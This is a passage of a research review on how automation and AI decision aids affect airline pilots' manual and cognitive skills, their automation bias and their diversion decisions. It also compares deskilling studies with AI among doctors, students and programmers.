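A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation. They remembered learning the skills well, but without earlier scores the study cannot show how much they had lost. The pilots had also volunteered, which may have attracted people who were confident of their flying. John Hansman of MIT told Inside Science that 16 pilots was a reasonable number for such an expensive experiment. That is a fair comment on the design, but results from so few pilots are still imprecise.

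The two kinds of skill are also hard to compare directly. Flying 11 knots off the assigned speed and descending below the minimum altitude each count as one error. The view that cognitive skills had declined more depends partly on how serious the errors were. In the navigation test, for example, the altitude errors averaged more than 4,600 feet.

### Studies that found more loss of manual control

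Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) was less reassuring about manual control. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave pilots a demanding hand-flying task, and an examiner judged that a significant proportion flew it poorly. Their performance depended on how much they had flown by hand recently, not over their whole careers. Recent practice particularly affected how well they held their airspeed. Ebbatson also analysed the pattern of the pilots' control movements, because a large aircraft's path can hide differences in how pilots fly it. In a 2010 paper, he and his colleagues again linked this pattern to very recent flying experience.

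Ebbatson describes an accident at East Midlands airport in England that shows how manual and cognitive problems can combine. The crew of an Airbus A321 chose to fly the approach by hand, following the flight director. They had not selected the approach mode, so the flight director gave no guidance to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly too high, which was easy to correct. The crew switched off the flight director and continued on raw data, but the pilot could not keep the approach stable and let the speed fall too far. He then had to raise the nose so steeply to slow the descent that the tail hit the runway. The investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named inadequate manual flying as a significant factor.

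The clearest evidence on how recent practice affects flying skill comes from comparisons of short-haul and long-haul crews. Long-haul pilots make far fewer landings, and the autopilot flies most of their cruise hours. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from the same airline. The captains averaged about 15,000 flight hours but only 3.4 landings in the previous month. The first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings.

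The airline scheduled pilots for the test instead of asking for volunteers, though volunteers replaced two captains who fell ill. Each pilot took over for an approach to Munich at night. The researchers then disabled the autopilot and flight director, leaving the pilot to follow the landing guidance beam by hand. Seven of the 27 captains strayed beyond the limits used in licence tests, compared with two of the 30 first officers. The captains' typical deviation from the beam was more than twice that of the first officers.

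The captains were 20 years older than the first officers on average, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew a much heavier aircraft. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap in performance. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann addressed some of these problems by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. The type of fleet predicted performance best, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or the time since flight school. But long-haul and short-haul fleets generally use different aircraft, and long-haul pilots fly fewer approaches and spend longer with the autopilot on. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a lack of practice but doesn't isolate the effect of automation.

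The disagreement with Casner and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They counted a pilot as off course on the approach only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues used the stricter limits from licence tests and also measured smaller deviations, so a rusty pilot could pass the first test and do badly on the second. The choice of pilots may also matter, since volunteers probably fly better than pilots an airline picks at random. In one phase, the 747 pilots also did worst when they had to fly on raw data, which the pilots in the German and British studies had to do too.

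The studies suggest that pilots without recent practice still know how to fly by hand but do it less accurately, especially when they lose the flight director. A long career does not prevent this, because pilots may have spent most of their flying hours watching the autopilot. They also may not notice the change. Haslbeck and colleagues report that the pilots in Gillen's research rated their skills more highly than their flying justified.

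### An experiment on flight planning

Unlike these studies, a small experiment by Volz and Dorneich followed people from learning a skill to losing it. It was published as *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* (2020), and Volz's earlier thesis, *Cognitive skill degradation* (2018), gives the details. The participants were 59 university students who had never planned a flight. They learned to calculate headings, flight times and fuel use with a hand-held flight computer, which works like a slide rule, and practised until they could pass a test without errors.

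The students then came back every two weeks to answer six questions, and 46 of them completed all five sessions. All three groups used the hand-held computer in the first and last sessions so that Volz could compare their scores. In the three middle sessions, one group kept using the hand-held computer, a second alternated between it and a tablet version that did the calculation, and a third used only the tablet.

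| Group | Method in sessions 2 to 4 | Correct in session 1 | Correct in session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | By hand each time | 73% | 50% |
| Alternating | Tablet, by hand, tablet | 75% | 47% |
| Automation | Tablet each time | 78% | 37% |

The automation group scored at least 95% with the tablet. When they went back to the manual method, their scores fell significantly more than the manual group's. They also took longer, about 10 minutes against 7, and found the work harder. But the three groups' final scores did not differ significantly, so the evidence for extra decay is weaker than it appears from the table.

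All the students got worse, including those who had never used the tablet. The manual group's score dropped from 73% to 53% in the first two weeks and then barely changed. They had received no feedback on their answers, so they may have repeated their mistakes. One short training session had probably not taught them the skill securely.

The experiment also had no group that stopped practising altogether for eight weeks. It shows that using the tablet was a poor substitute for practice by hand, but not whether the tablet did more harm than a break. The participants were beginners, and the tablet was conventional automation that carried out fixed calculations, so the size of the effect may differ for airline pilots or AI tools.

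Before the experiment, Volz interviewed pilots about how they plan flights. They preferred to let software do the exact calculations but made a rough estimate of their own so they would notice a result that looked wrong. They said that inexperienced pilots tend to trust the software fully and may not question its answer even when someone has typed in the wrong figures. Estimating is therefore useful even when the automation is working.

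### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Estimating was also among the skills that seemed to fade in *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a Honeywell study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The study tested 24 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 or Boeing 737. Eight were flying regularly, eight had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight for 12 to 24 months. The pilots flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, during which air traffic control sometimes asked them to change speed, climb faster or wait in a holding pattern.

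Pilots who had been away still understood the basic principles of the aircraft's engines and flight controls, and they remembered the terrain around Phoenix and the traffic flow at Los Angeles. They had forgotten more about the automation. Some could not remember where to find information in the flight management system, how to engage the mode they wanted or how the modes affected one another. So operating the automation is a cognitive skill that pilots can lose. These pilots' ability to gather information, combine it and make estimates also appeared to fade more than their ability to plan and predict. With only eight pilots in each group, though, some of the differences may be due to chance.

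One of the tasks was to program a holding pattern into the flight management system. Twelve of the 24 pilots got it wrong, and those who were still flying regularly did no better than the others, so time away from flying could not explain the errors. Lubold and colleagues point out that how well pilots first learn a skill affects how much of it they keep. Some of these pilots may never have learned the task well. Others may have lost the skill through lack of use, since a pilot can fly every week and rarely program a hold.

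A single test cannot show whether a pilot has lost a skill or never acquired it, because the score is poor either way. A pilot who has lost a skill may need only a refresher, since people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. A pilot who never acquired it needs to be taught from the beginning, and may not realise that anything is missing.

The 747 pilots had all learned to fly on raw data and navigate by radio beacons before automation took over. But only 13 of the 16 reported much early training in puzzling instrument readings, so gaps in training may explain some of the failures to diagnose a fault. Casner and colleagues warn that their finding about manual control depends on pilots having first mastered the skill. If airlines and flight schools cut back on hand-flying and instrument scanning in early training, the finding may not apply to the pilots they train.

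AI tools could bring the same problem to tasks that crews still do largely themselves. For instance, crews choosing a new destination now have to compare the airports themselves, but the COMBI prototype would do this for them. A captain who has made many such comparisons would have some basis for questioning COMBI's suggestions, at least until the skill faded. A new first officer who had always used the tool might never develop that basis. Researchers are already studying whether doctors, students and programmers who use AI lose skills or fail to develop them.

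## How AI advice changes a pilot's reasoning, and how design can protect it

Advice from a machine can change how a pilot reasons during a single flight, whereas losing a skill takes months or years. Without a tool, a pilot choosing a diversion airport gathers facts about weather, fuel and runways, thinks of some airports, compares them and picks one. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) calls this forward reasoning. When a screen shows a recommended airport first, pilots tend to reason backward, starting from the recommendation and looking for reasons to accept or reject it.

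Backward reasoning narrows the search, because a pilot who finds nothing wrong with the recommended airport has little reason to think of others. It also leads the pilot to look up the details of that airport and not those further down the list. The pilot then judges an answer without having examined the problem, and may miss a difficulty that would otherwise be obvious, such as a dozen other aircraft heading for the same runway.

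*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes interviews in which pilots said that they would not trust AI blindly, but also rejected the idea of reviewing every recommendation. Zhang and Reicherts explain this apparent contradiction by the effort involved. Reviewing someone else's answer is an extra task that does not fit into the pilot's own way of reaching a decision, and it gets harder as the decision gets more complex.

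### Acting on bad advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. It produces commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in an experiment with 80 students, which she describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a computer screen while watching gauges and reporting when they passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong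 instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it had not announced, while students without it missed 0.2. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the other group, because the aid was usually right. A designer who looked only at the total score would conclude that the aid was a success.

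Too much faith in the aid does not explain the errors very well, because the students underestimated it. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They followed it anyway, so telling pilots that a tool is fallible may not be enough to make them check it. Skitka suggests that people may make commission errors because they don't look for other evidence, or because they see it and discount it. Putting the evidence next to the advice should help with the first problem but would do little about the second.

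Professional pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised cockpits fly scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilot trials from the same line of research, on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that an engine fire has five signs besides the message on the alerting display. When the display falsely announced a fire during the flight, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

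These pilots knew the right principle but did not apply it. However, a fire warning calls for a quick response, so the result may overstate how readily pilots follow less urgent advice. Workload probably matters too. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks and the manual ones compete for their attention. Pilots face similar conditions in an emergency.

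These experiments date from the 1990s and used conventional automation or simple programmed aids. The aids alerted people to single events and gave instructions for responding, whereas many AI tools are meant to help with a whole plan.

### A poor route across Texas

One early experiment did involve a whole plan. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to replan four flights around bad weather. All could sketch a route on a map and have a computer work out the fuel and timing. Ten had only this tool. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. For the last ten, the computer also proposed a route without being asked, as soon as it detected a problem with the original. The system was conventional automation and treated the weather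 forecast as certain.

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, this made the computer's first suggestion a poor one. The route ran between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. One of the ten pilots who only sketched chose it, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who saw it automatically. The differences are in the expected direction, but with only ten pilots in each group, they could easily be due to chance.

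The experiment has stronger evidence that the suggestions changed how pilots thought. Pilots thought more critically when they built a route themselves than when they judged a finished one. On a flight east from Portland, the computer suggested a reasonable route around the north of a storm, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion took it. Only two of the ten sketchers chose the same path, and six stayed further north. The sketchers drew their routes leg by leg, so they had to zoom in on the point where they would turn back towards their destination. There they could see how close the next leg came to the forecast storm, and they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the suggested route on a map of the whole country and decided that it was fine.

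Some of the pilots who accepted the poor route on the San Antonio flight had looked for alternatives first. Of the ten who were given it automatically, nine worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew the better route to the west but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence towards its end. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore regard "overreliance" as too shallow an explanation, since these pilots judged the alternatives more strictly than the route already on the screen.

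Planning by hand did not guarantee a good route either. The sketcher who chose the poor route had built it one leg at a time, without any suggestion. Another went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route. On a flight from Oakland, four of the ten sketchers turned south into headwinds, while 19 of the 20 pilots with more computer help took the faster northern route. Merely withholding suggestions would prevent a tool's mistakes from misleading pilots, but it would not help pilots avoid planning mistakes of their own.

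### Four versions of a diversion tool

Zhang and colleagues studied the same question with a tool designed to represent modern AI support. They recruited 32 pilots, 30 of them first officers, from four German airlines. Each pilot flew alone in a desktop Airbus A320 simulator and made three diversion decisions with the help of a tablet. The tablet showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with their runways, their weather and the fuel that would remain on arrival.

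Each pilot used one of four versions, with eight pilots per version. The first had no AI features. The second recommended up to three airports once an emergency had begun. The third gave what the researchers call continuous support. Throughout the flight, it highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red, and it adjusted the highlights when the pilot entered the type of emergency. This is a form of process support, which is AI help that informs each step of the pilot's own reasoning and does not begin with a finished recommendation. The fourth gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

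The software imitated an AI tool, but it ranked airports using a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand instead of machine learning. The formula weighed so many factors that pilots would have struggled to tell why one airport ranked above another, and the output of many AI tools is similarly hard to explain.

The third decision was the hardest. On a flight from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg, the pilots learned about an hour before landing that a power cut had closed Hamburg's airport. The tool ranked Hanover first because it was the usual alternate and has good ground connections to Hamburg. But every other flight bound for Hamburg also had to divert, and in the real closure that inspired the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The tool had no traffic data. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI ignored anything missing from the table, and had encouraged them to consider whatever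 they would on a real flight.

| Version | What the pilot saw | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Map and table, in an emergency only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Up to three recommended airports, in an emergency only | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Highlighted problems at each airport, throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Highlighted problems in normal flight, recommended airports in an emergency | 3 of 8 |

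This scenario comes closer to testing adaptive expertise than the false alarms did, because the pilots had to consider something the tool left out. The recommendations seem to have made that harder. Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of the traffic, and both had first set aside the tool's suggestions to think for themselves.

The evidence in favour of process support is weaker. Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant, and the groups were too small to tell whether continuous support was better than recommendations. The pilots without AI did best. Some pilots who chose Hanover may have been following the airline as well as the tool, because the researchers told anyone who asked that the airline would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf.

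Continuous support may have misled pilots through its colours. The runways at Berlin and some other airports were slightly wet, and the tool highlighted this in red. Pilots without AI barely mentioned the wetness or said it was not critical. Many who saw the red highlights agreed that it was harmless but still found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover. A highlight that wrongly marks something as important can push a pilot towards the wrong airport, even if the tool recommends nothing.

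### A sick passenger over the Atlantic

An earlier decision in the same study shows how the two designs work when time is short. An airliner flying from Tenerife to Munich is about halfway between the island and the European mainland when a passenger develops severe chest pain. A doctor on board suspects a heart attack. The nearest suitable airport is Casablanca. Faro, in Portugal, is about ten minutes further away, and the crew could also return to Tenerife.

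When the tool gives a ranked list of airports, the pilot first consults it after the passenger falls ill. The pilot selects "medical emergency", and Casablanca appears at the top of the list, with flying time, weather and other criteria shown beside it as reasons. The pilot looks for anything that would rule Casablanca out, perhaps glances at the flying time to Faro, and turns towards Casablanca if nothing seems wrong. This is a sensible way to check the tool's answer, but the pilot starts from a single airport, and the reasons cover only the factors the tool used.

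With process support, the pilot has had the table open during the cruise. As the aircraft crosses the sea, the pilot can watch the flying times change and see which airports have problems with weather or runways. The pilot might already have decided that Casablanca would be best in a very urgent situation. When the passenger falls ill, the highlights change to suit a medical emergency, and the pilot adds what could not have been known before, such as how far the nearest hospital is from each airport. The pilot then confirms or changes the plan. Five of the eight pilots with continuous support used a plan they had prepared this way.

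Pilots who had only recommendations took about as long to decide as those who had only continuous support or no AI. Those with both decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with only recommendations, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues think a recommendation takes time to check when the pilot has not yet thought about the problem, but very little when it matches a plan the pilot already has. Six of the eight pilots with both features used the recommendation as confirmation.

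Preparation helped less in the other two scenarios. In one, an engine failed during the climb out of Geneva, and by the time the pilots had dealt with it, the aircraft had moved and they had to reassess their options. They decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster with the three AI versions than with the plain table, but the result for recommendations alone again fell just short of the usual standard. At Hamburg, the pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination and had plenty of time to choose one. Decision times differed little between the versions. A prepared plan is most useful when the emergency resembles the one the pilot imagined, so continuous support may offer less protection in an emergency the pilot did not foresee.

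The medical case supports no conclusions about errors, because 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. The researchers had not expected this. Four pilots they consulted beforehand had preferred to stay in Europe, and 14 of the pilots in the study said they would normally prefer Faro, but the urgency changed their minds. Seven of the eight pilots without AI also chose Casablanca, so the tool's advice probably made little difference.

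The study did not measure workload. Thirty of the pilots said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Six thought there was too much. Process support also gives pilots something else to watch during normal flight, when they may have other work to do.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveCoPilot*, did try to measure workload, but for a much simpler task. Their system guides a pilot through a preflight checklist in a virtual reality cockpit. A sensor on the head measures changes in blood flow in the front of the brain, which a computer uses to estimate the load on the pilot's working memory, perception and attention. A large language model then selects how to present the next step, using text, speech or a virtual hand that points at the right control. The system gives overloaded pilots only essential guidance, mostly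 visual, and gives underloaded pilots more detail.

Eight licensed pilots tried the system and two comparison versions, one with random feedback. With AdaptiveCoPilot, their working memory and perception were more often at what the researchers considered the best level of load, and they finished sooner. The trial was small. A checklist also always has a correct next step, and the system gives information about that step if the pilot does not act within 20 seconds. The results therefore concern how AI can present a known procedure, and do not show whether it can help a pilot reason through a new problem. The prompts could even spare pilots the effort of remembering, which might reduce the practice they get.

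Neither study measured how much pilots learned or retained. Process support is likely to give pilots more practice, since they can use it to compare airports on every flight, while they would use a recommendation tool only when something has gone wrong. Nine of the pilots in the diversion study said that continuous support helped them get to know the tool and stay aware of their surroundings, but each used it for a single session. After a hundred uneventful flights, pilots might stop looking at the table, just as the 747 pilots' minds wandered when the autopilot was on.

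### Do the proposed remedies work?

Airlines can train pilots to challenge AI advice, and designers have tried to build safeguards into the tools. The most common safeguard is an explanation of how the AI reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues reviewed earlier research, most of it on simple tasks with non-experts, and found that explanations had mixed results. Explanations often make people trust the AI more whether or not it is right, and this can happen to experts too. One study found that explanations could reduce overreliance under certain conditions, but it is doubtful that those conditions occur often in practice.

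Only three pilots in the diversion study asked why the tool had recommended a particular airport, while 17 asked what its figures included, such as whether the flying time allowed for the approach and whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. With answers to such questions, pilots know what they still have to check themselves. But the Hamburg result suggests that this openness has limits. The pilots knew that the AI used only the information in the table, and most of those with recommendations still overlooked the traffic.

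Showing how confident the AI is looks more promising. A pilot who knows only that a tool is right 90% of the time cannot tell whether its current advice is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, therefore tested a display that continually updated an aid's confidence in its own performance. The review by Zhang and colleagues reports that confidence displays have repeatedly helped people use AI advice when they should and ignore it otherwise. But the confidence figures have to be accurate, and a model can be highly confident and wrong. For example, a tool that has no data on the traffic at Hanover cannot account for that traffic in its confidence figure.

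An AI aid may also help more if it describes the situation and lets the pilot decide what to do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested aids for handling ice on the aircraft, comparing status displays, which reported the condition, with command displays, which told the pilot how to respond. Both helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. This matters for adaptive expertise because it suggests that wrong commands are particularly harmful when pilots have little experience to judge them by.

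Layton and colleagues suggested showing several good options, such as the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to compare them. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the computer's options and miss a better one, or not notice that all of them were poor. The diversion study gives some support to that warning. The recommendation version marked up to three airports, with Hanover first and Düsseldorf third, but did not mark Berlin. Seven of the eight pilots without AI chose Berlin, while none of the eight who had only recommendations did.

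Another remedy is to make people give their own view before they see the AI's. Zhang and colleagues' review found that this reduces overreliance, as does making people wait for the recommendation. But users dislike it, and they get no help from the AI while they work out their own answer, a delay that could matter in an emergency.

Zhang and Reicherts describe a variation in which the AI builds on the person's plan. In an experiment on investing, one version of a tool based on large language models recommended a set of funds. Another version asked participants to write down their plan and their reasons, then commented on what they might have missed. With the second version, people built slightly more diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. However, writing out their reasoning took effort, they got fewer new ideas, and feedback could come too late, when they no longer wanted to change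 their plan. Participants were evenly split in their preference.

Some pilots in the diversion study proposed a similar arrangement. One compared the AI to a captain who asks for the first officer's view before naming a preferred airport, because the first officer might otherwise simply agree. An airline could get the pilot's first view in a few seconds by having the pilot tap an airport on the map, with no written argument required. Testing would be needed to find out whether so little effort is enough to start forward reasoning.

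Some tools also let the pilot change how the AI weighs its criteria, which can prompt critical thinking or help the pilot avoid it. A few pilots used this feature to find out why the tool had not listed their favourite airport. Most of them relaxed the criteria until the airport appeared and then felt reassured, although this is a poor test of a plan. One could not get his airport listed and reconsidered his decision.

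A single-session test may overstate how well any of these remedies works. Zhang and Reicherts report experiments in which people relied more on wrong recommendations as they used an AI repeatedly, even in short sessions. People also relied on the AI more when decisions were difficult, because a recommendation did little to help them understand the problem. These findings come from general research on decision-making and may not hold for airline pilots, but pilots would use a cockpit tool for years and would need it most for difficult decisions.

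### Options or a clear answer

The European and international pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, want to limit the AI's role. Their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, says that AI should "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". They also want the tool to show how it selected the options and how confident it is in them. The pilot should decide which option to take, if any, and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output.

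The associations have an interest in protecting pilots' authority, but they also make a practical argument about responsibility. If an AI system helps make a decision, it may be unclear who is liable for the result. Pilots might then choose the option that shifts blame away from them, even if it is not the safest. The associations also point out that an AI system may invent a solution outside the conditions it was designed for, without making this clear to the pilot. A pilot who is used to choosing among options can at least reject all of them.

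Many pilots would still like a recommendation. In the diversion study, 17 of the 32 found recommendations helpful or suggested adding them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Pilots who favoured them valued being able to focus quickly on good options. One said that a thorough analysis could take hours, but a crew might have fuel for only half an hour and would then have to go by instinct. Another wanted the system to recognise when a situation was serious enough that the crew should land somewhere even if it meant breaking a limit. A few also said that AI does not overlook things under time pressure and can suggest good airports that the crew do not know well.

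Conventional automation already gives pilots direct orders when they have only seconds to act. Ground proximity warning systems, which became mandatory on US commercial aircraft in 1974, tell a crew to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Nobody would want a list of options at that point. But such a system is built to detect a single danger that calls for a single response. A decision to divert depends on many factors, some of which may be missing from the tool's data, and the crew usually has at least a few minutes to make it. The case for a clear answer is therefore strongest where a tool has a narrow job and a long record of doing it reliably. The icing experiment suggests that the case is weakest in unfamiliar conditions, even though pilots may want an answer most in those conditions.

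The associations' rule may also allow more than they intend. The recommendation version of the diversion tool offered up to three airports, showed the criteria behind them and left the choice to the pilot. It met most of the associations' demands, though it gave no confidence figures, and it still led six of eight pilots to a crowded airport. The timing of the advice may matter as much as the number of options. In the medical emergency, the fastest decisions came from pilots who had already made a plan when the recommendation arrived, so a tool could give a clear answer and still leave the pilot's reasoning intact if the answer came after the pilot had made a plan.

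## What AI use in other work shows about losing skill

No published study seems to have followed pilots through months of AI use and then tested what they could do without it. The pilots in the diversion study used their tool for a single session, and the longer-term evidence from airlines concerns conventional automation. But researchers have tested doctors, students and programmers with the AI switched off. The results for experienced doctors conflict. In two randomised experiments, people still learning a skill ended up knowing less after some kinds of AI help.

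### Experienced doctors looking for polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the large bowel with a camera for polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected polyps on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous type of polyp.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall of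 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

It would be surprising if disuse caused this apparent deskilling in three months. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and they still did almost half of their examinations without AI in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. That explanation fits the timing better, but it describes a change in attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

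The patients may also have changed. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, no more than before they had it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that their age and sex do not explain. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. They found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

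In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed another interpretation, which they called skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole bowel or deciding what to do about a polyp. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that trials were now needed to test whether the effect was real.

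A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

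| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a fall of about 30%, so an effect of that size looks unlikely in Norway, although the Polish study counted adenomas rather than polyps.

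Both results could still be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using the tool. The AI also did not improve the experienced Norwegians' detection rate, so they may never have depended on it.

The trial provides weaker evidence about the less experienced doctors. On average, they did their final examinations about 17 months after their first, and they would normally have improved in that time. The trial had no comparison group that never used AI, so it cannot show whether the tool slowed their learning. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

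*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2026), a three-year study of 53 doctors, found that those who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those who started with low rates did not change significantly. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, and the experience doctors gained over the three years could hide a small harmful effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

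### Students and programmers learning with AI

The evidence on learners is stronger because researchers randomly assigned access to AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

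During the practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat tool much like ChatGPT that ran on the language model GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints rather than the full answer. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students with only books, but 17% lower on the exam. The exam gap was 5.4 percentage points, compared with the book group's average of 32%. By a standard calculation, the true gap could be from about 1 to 10 points. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the book group on the exam.

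Copying answers from GPT Base explains the harm to students better than the AI's mistakes do, even though it gave the right answer only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues matched each exam problem to its practice problem. Where the AI tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, its users did worse on that problem, but there was no clear sign that they also did worse on the matching exam problem. The students' most common message was a request for the answer. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, so asking people how well they are learning may not reveal the problem.

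Students took the exam right after the practice, so the experiment measured what they learned from a single lesson, not what they retained for months.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

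The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports a 17% difference, and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67%. But 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. A pilot study with 20 other programmers also found lower quiz scores with AI, but its AI users finished sooner.

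The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill close to what pilots need when they diagnose a fault. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. They probably learned from this how the library fails. The researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged people to hand the work to the AI. As in the school experiment, the test came immediately after the tasks.

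The participants in both experiments ended with less skill because they had learned less, not because they had lost any. Over half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, so being skilled in a field does not prevent people from learning a new part of it badly.

### Ways of using AI that did less harm

The 26 programmers who had AI used it in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched their screen recordings and sorted most of the programmers into six patterns of use.

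| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
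| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts finished almost as fast as those who had it do everything, and scored far higher. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better or keener learners. The groups were also tiny, and the highest-scoring one had only two people.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports similar results from a controlled experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant available and later without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone, but how often they asked mattered less than how much of the reasoning they still did themselves. Weaker solvers may also have asked for more help, which would account for part of the link between asking for help and doing worse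 later.

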